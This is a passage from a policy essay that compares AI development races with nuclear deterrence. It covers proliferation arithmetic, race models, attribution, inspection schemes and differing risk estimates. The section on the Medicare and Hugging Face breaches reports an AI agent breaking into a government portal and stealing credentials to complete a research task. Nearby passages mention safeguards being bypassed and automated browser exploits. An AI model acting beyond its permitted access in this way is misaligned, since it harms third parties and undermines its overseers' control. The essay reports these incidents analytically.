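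But a developer short of chips has a reason to give its model away, because other companies can then run it on their own computers. Krywko suggests this may be why releasing the weights makes sense for Moonshot. If so, chip controls slow the developer down but also encourage it to spread its model.

Chips differ from uranium in other ways. Physics sets a fairly firm minimum on the plutonium a bomb needs, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI. Nuclear inspectors can also look for activities that a peaceful programme does not need, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero see no such clear division in AI, where the system that helps chemists find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls only delay competitors. That seems right, though delay was also much of what nuclear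 controls achieved, and a few years would be enough for some purposes. Chips might also help outsiders check whether a developer is keeping its promises.

### The falling cost of a dangerous model

Chip controls and capital costs limit how many developers can build the best model in the world, but they do much less to limit how many can have a dangerous one. Matching the best model gets more expensive as the leaders spend more, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. If a model becomes dangerous at a particular level, only the leaders will reach that level at first, but many other developers will eventually follow.

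Cybersecurity provides the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu had released a model with similarly strong abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI's own experiments also showed that the model was dangerous. In an offline test, which Bogaart and colleagues describe, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each,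 but it failed against Chrome.

Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months. That was useful, and defenders can use the open model too. But one developer's decision to hold back could keep the ability from others only for a short time.

The price will probably keep falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That figure covers running models on tests of mathematics, science and games, and training costs may behave differently. If the cost of the Firefox attack fell at the same rate, it would be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less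 earlier.

McNamara also expected the bomb to get cheaper, but most states still did not build one, because a low price alone gave them no reason to. The bomb has no commercial use, and outside pressure made owning one less attractive. A capable AI model can earn money as soon as it is finished, so the states' reasons for not building the bomb mostly do not apply to AI companies.

A loss of control may require a more capable model than a browser attack does. If so, one of the leading developers would build the first such model, and the others would reach that level some months later, perhaps with better safety methods to copy. Those methods would help only if they spread as fast as the models and the newcomers used them.

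### The arithmetic of numbers

Suppose that each of n developers has a chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent, like separate throws of a die. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Each new developer also makes it less likely that all of a developer's rivals will hold back. If each rival independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all n − 1 rivals do so is 0.95^(n − 1). The table uses a risk of 2 per cent for each developer. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

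| Number of developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that all the others hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 95% |
| 9 | 17% | 66% |
| 30 | 45% | 23% |

A risk that looks tolerable when one developer takes it becomes alarming when thirty do, even if none is more reckless than the others. The right-hand column shows why a group is harder to trust than a single rival. In the earlier race between two developers, with a prize of 10, holding back was worthwhile if the rival was more than about 21 per cent likely to do the same. With a prize of 25, the threshold was about 90 per cent. If similar payoffs applied among nine developers, a 66 per cent chance that all eight rivals would hold back would be enough for the smaller prize but not for the larger one. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each rival would have to be almost 99 per cent likely to hold back. A larger group is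 also more likely to include someone who badly underestimates the danger.

A new nuclear-armed state has a more mixed effect. It brings its own chance of an accident, so the first formula applies to it too, and it creates new pairs of states that might fight. Nine states form 36 possible pairs, and a tenth would add nine more, although many pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel. But the new state can also retaliate, which makes others less likely to attack it, as Waltz argued. A new AI developer adds to the risk of an accident without reducing the risk from its rivals, because deterrence does not make their systems behave better. The new developer may do useful safety research, but entering the race does not guarantee that.

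Easier entry weakens the inference from nuclear history. Even Waltz, who welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, wanted it to be slow. Nuclear states acquired their first weapons nearly eight years apart on average. In AI, a downloadable equivalent of a leading model appears a few months after it.

### Does a new rival make the others less careful?

The arithmetic so far keeps each developer's risk fixed, but a new competitor may also push existing developers to take more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise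 causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much it minds losing. A further parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 4, the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by four times what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

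In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, safety depends on what the teams know. It can never exceed 1, but below that limit the rules are:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses that skill divided by e(n − 1) + 1.
- If all the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second divided by e.

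The last rule follows from what the second team could gain by overtaking. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to cut further. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it.

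The next table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.5, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What the teams know | Maximum skill (µ) | 2 teams | 5 teams | 9 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| Their own skill | 1 | 56% | 72% | 82% |
| Everyone's skill | 1 | 42% | 67% | 80% |
| Nothing | 4 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Their own skill | 4 | 5% | 4% | 28% |
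| Everyone's skill | 4 | 12% | 27% | 41% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In the table, the risk falls from 5 per cent with two teams to 4 per cent with five.

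The exception disappears as more teams join. With five teams, a team needs a skill of 3 to be fully safe, and many have it. With nine, it would need 5, which is above the maximum, so every team compromises on safety and the risk rises to 28 per cent. If enmity is above zero, adding enough teams always has this effect. Teams that know nothing stay perfectly safe until there are too many of them.

AI developers in 2026 are probably closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's skill, since independent testers publish scores for new AI systems within days. Unreleased systems make this knowledge less complete. In that case, the model gives no reason to worry less about new entrants, but it does suggest which ones matter. The leader responds only to the second team, so a company two months behind puts more pressure on it than twenty companies that are two years behind. Those twenty could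 still cause accidents once their systems were dangerous enough. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries. They assume each bit of safety a team gives up brings the same advantage, a considerable simplification. If safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, a new competitor might have less effect than the table suggests.

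### When developers fail together

AI developers use similar training methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so treating their risks as independent is a convenient simplification. Developers that distil a rival's model, or start from its open weights, may copy its flaws along with its abilities.

If all nine developers' risk came from a single shared flaw, the chance of a catastrophe would be 2 per cent instead of 17. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Shared flaws therefore make a catastrophe less likely for a given level of individual risk, but they could also make it worse, because several systems might fail at once and leave no developer with a trustworthy AI to help contain the damage. A shared flaw is easier to fix in that one discovery can warn everyone, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight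 model, and people who have downloaded it may never install the fix.

Decisions to hold back may not be independent either. If eight rivals all copied the same leader, the chance that all of them held back would be 95 per cent rather than 66. A law could link their decisions more reliably. Of the nine developers counted above, five are based in the United States and four in China. If each government were 95 per cent likely to restrain all its own companies, the chance that all nine held back would be about 90 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if each company decided independently. Neither government could restrain everyone who had already downloaded a model.

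## Can anyone tell who is taking the risk?

A government can restrain its AI developers only if it knows what they are doing. A developer willing to hold back if its rivals do also needs to know whether they are. Both depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act or caused a harm. Before a catastrophe, attribution would show who is getting close to a dangerous step. After a smaller accident, it determines who pays for the damage and who can learn from it, but it would help no one after the worst catastrophe.

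Nuclear deterrence depends on attribution even in the worst case, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has no reason to fear retaliation. Anonymity would not protect an AI developer from a global catastrophe that it caused, but it matters for survivable accidents, because an unidentified developer can leave others to bear the damage. If victims trace only a quarter of these accidents to their source, fines must be four times as large to keep the average penalty per accident the same as if every accident were traced.

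### How states detect nuclear tests and attacks

In August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, and President Truman announced the discovery less than four weeks after the test. Some senior American officials still doubted that their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy.

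Detection once depended on a few aircraft, but there is now an international network of 300 sensor stations, described in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The network operates even though the test ban treaty it supports has never come into force. Some stations pick up the waves an explosion sends through the ground, sea or air, which analysts use to locate it much as they would an earthquake. Others sample the air for radioactive material, and analysts run a model of the world's winds backwards to estimate where it came from. Verification cost about $100 million in 2020. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the small one in 2006.

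A missile attack would usually be easy to trace, because satellites can detect the heat of a launch and locate it. A launch from the open ocean would not by itself identify the submarine's owner, but few states have missile submarines. A bomb hidden in a lorry would have no launch point, so investigators would use nuclear forensics to analyse the debris for clues to the bomb's design. They would also measure its mix of isotopes (different forms of an element), which depends on the reactor or enrichment plant that made the material. They would then look for a match among samples from known sources. Without a match, they might only be able to rule out some suspects.

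Investigators could also use ordinary police and intelligence work. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013) used a decade of terrorist attacks to judge whether a state could deliver a bomb anonymously through terrorists. Investigators identified the perpetrators of 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country. That figure covers only the attackers, but Lieber and Press argue that their sponsor would be easy to find, because few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. This is a good reason for a state not to hand over a bomb, but the argument applies less to stolen material.

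Even a system built to detect nuclear explosions can leave it unclear whether a test took place and who carried it out. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica, the pattern an atmospheric nuclear explosion produces. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it was probably not an explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite. Many intelligence officials and later researchers disagreed and suspected an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help, but neither government has admitted to one.

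### What can outsiders see of AI development?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also use a powerful model for its own research without anyone outside noticing. The Modern War Institute essay argues that superintelligence may take people some time to recognise and is unlikely to produce a signal like the one the paper filters caught.

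*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies a deeper problem. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI model will cause harm. Some researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a model compute, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector with full access to a model might therefore still be unable to tell whether it was safe.

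Rival governments may see more than the public does. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to watch American projects closely, and thinks the projects' security is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. He adds that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than finding out what a rival is building. Governments also find it hard to use secret intelligence in public. Baker suggests that nuclear inspectors help because other countries may believe them when they would not believe a foreign intelligence agency, but AI has no such inspectors.

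### The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the answer, so it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. It retrieved internal files but no individual patient records, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The table follows the timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

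| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
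| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |

Detection failed first, on both sides. Services Australia began its checks only after reading the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and found it only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of its agents' earlier activity. The search was difficult because the review covered billions of runs, but OpenAI had an answer within a few weeks of starting to look.

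Disclosure also failed, because OpenAI waited at least another 29 days and then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. This delay is harder to excuse, because by then the company knew what its agent had done and whose portal it was. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

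The email also wrongly said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and again at a parliamentary hearing in October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was partial, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards said that his company would have told the government within days, but this claim is untested because Anthropic had found no such breach of its own.

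Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly but could not tell who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion that week and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or whether that model was open-weight.

OpenAI did not know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on the day of the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents. It announced this the next day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's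 *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026).

In both cases, people learned who was responsible because OpenAI searched its own records and came forward. We would not know about similar accidents at a developer that kept poor records or said nothing. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because someone who runs one on private computers may keep no records.

### What the reporting laws require

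California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, the activity outsiders can see least. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

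If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. But the Californian law probably did not cover the breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's website and hurts nobody seems to fall outside these categories. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California, not Australia.

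The Californian deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. It could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI spent deciding what to say, but not the 54 days before that. A developer that never reviews its agents' activity may never face a deadline. Better laws would cover serious near misses and require developers to keep and check records and notify the victim. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Information Age expects the Australian government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

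### Could inspectors verify what developers do?

Reporting laws deal with accidents that have already happened. To find out who is approaching a dangerous step, governments would need to check on development itself. Baker argues that the main difficulties could become about as manageable as those of nuclear arms control, at least for training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Data centres of that size are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips. Baker draws on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly like this:

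1. States declare where their advanced chips are, and inspectors check the declarations.
2. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.
3. The developer gives the inspectors a record of the training, under conditions that protect its secrets.
4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record is consistent with the fingerprints.

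Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden training run, and inspectors check s chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of those chips is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 1 per cent of the chips took part, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding one that did, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. This works only for chips the inspectors know about. Smugglers apparently moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

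Secret sites were also the main weakness of the basic nuclear inspections, which missed hidden facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to building a bomb, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Under an additional agreement, inspectors can now visit many more places, some at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, but it has been tested little. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while under it, and inspectors discovered that it was doing undeclared work.

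Developers will object that inspectors might steal their secrets. The Soviet Union rejected inspections for the same reason in the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements, but accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and later for long-range ones. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI and expanding it when governments are willing. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. But someone must first develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips.

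A later report by Baker and others, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describes six approaches that could back each other up. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The last three could help reveal what a developer does inside its own data centres, because an employee may know what a model is working on when a chip counter doesn't show it.

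Even imperfect inspections could make restraint easier. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is holding back. If inspections catch 80 per cent of secret projects and never raise a false alarm, a clean result increases that chance to 83 per cent. If they catch 90 per cent, it rises to 91 per cent. In the earlier race for a prize of 25, holding back required about 90 per cent confidence, so only the better inspections would be enough, and only just.

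Institutions could therefore solve much of the problem, though some parts would take much longer than others. Within a year or so, a legislature could require prompt disclosure. Reliable chip inspections need new technology and an agreement between rivals, and judging whether a model is dangerous needs scientific methods that nobody has yet. However good the institutions are, inspectors may still be unable to monitor widely available open-weight models, because a system for watching large data centres will miss people who run a model on a few machines.

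The nuclear powers had more time to arrange inspections than AI developers have. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades before they let each other's inspectors see their missiles in the late 1980s. They could manage without inspections partly because a nuclear attack would have been obvious. AI developers would have to hold back from steps that their rivals mostly cannot see, so until inspections exist, nuclear history is weaker evidence that they will show restraint.

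## Do AI developers agree on how large the danger is?

Even a developer that could watch all its rivals would have to judge how dangerous its own next model was. The equivalent judgement was much easier for nuclear leaders. They had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, and in March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful at Bikini Atoll. Its designers had expected a yield of roughly 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone. Still, nobody needed an accurate estimate of the yield to see what such a bomb would do to Moscow or New York.

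### The crystal ball

In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), Albert Carnesale, Joseph Nye and other Harvard scholars compared this knowledge to a crystal ball in which leaders could see how a nuclear war would end before they started one. In *Inevitability and War*, Nye (2014) suggests that the Austrian emperor, the German Kaiser and the Russian tsar might have been more prudent in 1914 if they had foreseen the loss of their thrones and empires by 1918. He thinks this foresight strongly influenced American and Soviet leaders during the Cuban missile crisis.

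Political leaders and scientists never fully agreed on D, the loss from a catastrophe, in the case of nuclear war. Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. In 1983 a team of American researchers calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter", but three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated a much milder cooling. On any of these views, though, a country that started a nuclear war with an equally armed country would probably lose its main cities. When Mao's government tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

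Leaders may not have needed nuclear weapons to see how terrible another world war would be. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the Second World War, which killed some 50 million people, had already made the prospect appalling to anyone who remembered it. If he is right, experience of disaster deserves more of the credit for the peace that nuclear weapons have received. AI developers have no comparable experience.

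The crystal ball showed leaders what a nuclear war would be like, but not how likely a particular step was to start one. According to *The Nuclear Seduction*, American, Soviet and other leaders on numerous occasions took actions that they admitted knowing could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They agreed about D, the damage a nuclear war would do, but gambled on p, the chance of catastrophe. AI developers disagree about p far more than nuclear leaders did when they considered a direct attack.

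### What people estimate

The most frequently quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with the answers of an audience at Harvard, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimates of well-known individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected estimates in a 2022 tournament whose participants included "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

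| Who | Date | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | published 2026 | Nearly the same question, with "unimpeded" added | median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
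| Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI | listed 2025 | "Doom", variously defined | below 0.01% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | listed 2025 | "Doom", variously defined | above 95% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers are weak evidence of opinion in general. But even the researchers differed widely, and a minority gave such high figures that the mean was more than three times the median. On a different question in 2023, 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

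Newer surveys do not settle the question. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers could support that policy whether they put the risk at 2 per cent or 50 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the question that researchers answered in 2023, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence.

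Heads of AI companies have often described the danger in strong terms without giving a number. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who put that risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 per cent. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

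Amodei's best-known estimate is a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. The fuller quotation in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes harm done by people, organisations and states, so his estimate for loss of control alone must be lower. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI methods, is listed at 50 per cent in one place and at 10 to 20 per cent in another. He has given the higher figure as his own impression and the lower one after allowing for colleagues who worry less.

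In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He rated the risk from current models as low, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. He worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and said that nobody at Anthropic had yet worked out how to align it.

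The number drew immediate objections. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected on similar grounds, though her article also changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Both are right that such figures are guesses, but a guess can be too low as easily as too high, so a lack of data does not make the danger small. A developer that deploys a model has in effect judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it has put a number on that risk.

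Official opinion in China has also become more worried, at least in print. In November 2026 "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026). The essay does not tell us what risk the leadership would accept.

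### When the most optimistic estimate decides

We can learn very little about what developers will do from an average of these estimates. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer will, as before, prefer mutual restraint only if it puts the risk above 10 per cent. The researchers' median estimate is below that level and their mean is above it, but restraint depends on whether every developer able to go ahead puts the risk above 10 per cent.

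Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why differing estimates are a problem even among people with good intentions. They imagine a group in which everyone wants only the common good and anyone can carry out a project alone. Each person estimates the project's value with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, the chance that at least one person wrongly judges it worthwhile grows with the size of the group, just as the chance of an accident grows with the number of developers.

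Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of four people would do so half the time, and at least one of nine would do so 79 per cent of the time. Nobody in the group is biased, but the project goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew it and kept it secret until the staff of an American magazine, The Progressive, worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

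Suppose five AI developers are competing for a prize of 10, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 90. If we ignore the cost of deploying, a developer that deploys alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p, where p is the probability of a catastrophe.

| Developer's estimate of p | Value of deploying alone | Holds back if the others do? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | no |
| 6% | 4 | no |
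| 12% | −2 | yes |
| 20% | −10 | yes |
| 35% | −25 | yes |

The average estimate is 15 per cent, high enough that a single decision-maker would stop the project, as would a majority vote, by three to two. But the two optimists go ahead, and the others then have little reason to wait, because holding back no longer protects them. With a deployment cost of 1, Tan's formula for a developer whose rival will deploy anyway gives a threshold of only about 1.5, even at an estimate of 35 per cent. All five therefore race, though most would have preferred that nobody did.

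If the most worried developer raised its estimate from 35 to 85 per cent, the average would rise from 15 to 25 per cent, but nobody's decision would change. If the five estimates were 11, 11, 12, 14 and 15 per cent, the average would fall to 12.6 per cent, but all five developers would be willing to hold back together. A narrower range of estimates can therefore encourage restraint more than a higher average.

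Any one of nine governments could also start a nuclear war, so the unilateralist's curse should apply to them too. It was weaker for them because a secure second strike left little room for optimism about the outcome. AI developers' estimates of the danger can differ a thousandfold, which considerably weakens the inference from nuclear history.

### Can developers correct for the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can also correct for the curse, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own valuation because winning suggests that they overestimated. In one example, a member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 1, rather than above 0. Hinton lowered his estimate of the danger because his colleagues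 worried less. This remedy depends on optimists also raising their estimates because others worry more.

A group can also agree to let a vote, a law or an existing institution decide. In 1974 American biologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the following year. National laws help less when several countries can act, since the government least worried about the danger may allow what the others forbid.

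Critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse is so bad in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that many advances came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. This is a fair point about leaks and scientific heresies, but it is less persuasive for AI, because people could usually correct the mavericks' mistakes afterwards and might be unable to do so after a loss of control. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues instead that fully rational people would escape the curse. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations.

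The model fits AI developers imperfectly. They share research and staff, so their errors are not independent, which makes an extreme outlier less likely. But the developer that wins keeps much of the gain, so it may go ahead when a selfless one would stop. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that people who fully accepted the danger did not start AI companies, and that the founders had found some way to believe things would be fine. If so, this self-selection probably biases the estimates of the people in charge towards optimism.

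### The saviour premium

The curse makes optimists go ahead, but worried developers may go ahead too if they think their rivals are worse. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy first the saviour premium. If a developer expects its own system to be safer than its rival's, deploying first lowers the expected loss by

D × (rival's p − own p).

Subtracting this premium from the cost of deploying gives a new threshold for the prize:

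V > [I − D × (rival's p − own p)] / (1 − own p).

Suppose a developer loses 1 by deploying and 100 in a catastrophe, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if it deploys and 30 per cent if its rival does. The premium is 10, and the threshold falls from 1.25 to −11.25. The developer would deploy even if the prize were worthless, to stop its rival from deploying first. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the threshold would fall to −123.75. A larger catastrophe here gives the developer a stronger reason to hurry, which is the opposite of the inference from nuclear restraint.

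Even slight self-confidence produces this effect. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, the threshold reaches zero once the developer thinks itself one percentage point safer than its rival. Tan finds this way of thinking in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who have each presented their own company's work as a safer alternative to someone else's. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong.

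The argument rests on two weak assumptions, which a developer that sees itself as a saviour ought to check. The first, shared by Tan's basic result, is that the rival will deploy anyway. With a worthless prize, deploying is worth −21 and letting the rival deploy is worth −30, but the result is 0 if neither deploys. The developer should therefore wait if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that its rival will hold back. The second assumption is that deploying first stops the rival. If both systems end up running and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 44 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from the rival's system alone.

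The physicists who built the first atomic bomb reasoned in a similar way. Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. This part of nuclear history carries over to AI, but it is about why people build dangerous things.

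The saviour's reasoning is hard to resist for anyone who believes the race is inevitable. Nye writes that ancient Athens broke its treaty with Sparta because its citizens thought war was coming anyway. Musk, who had once warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had joined the race after realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

### Would near-certain death stop them?

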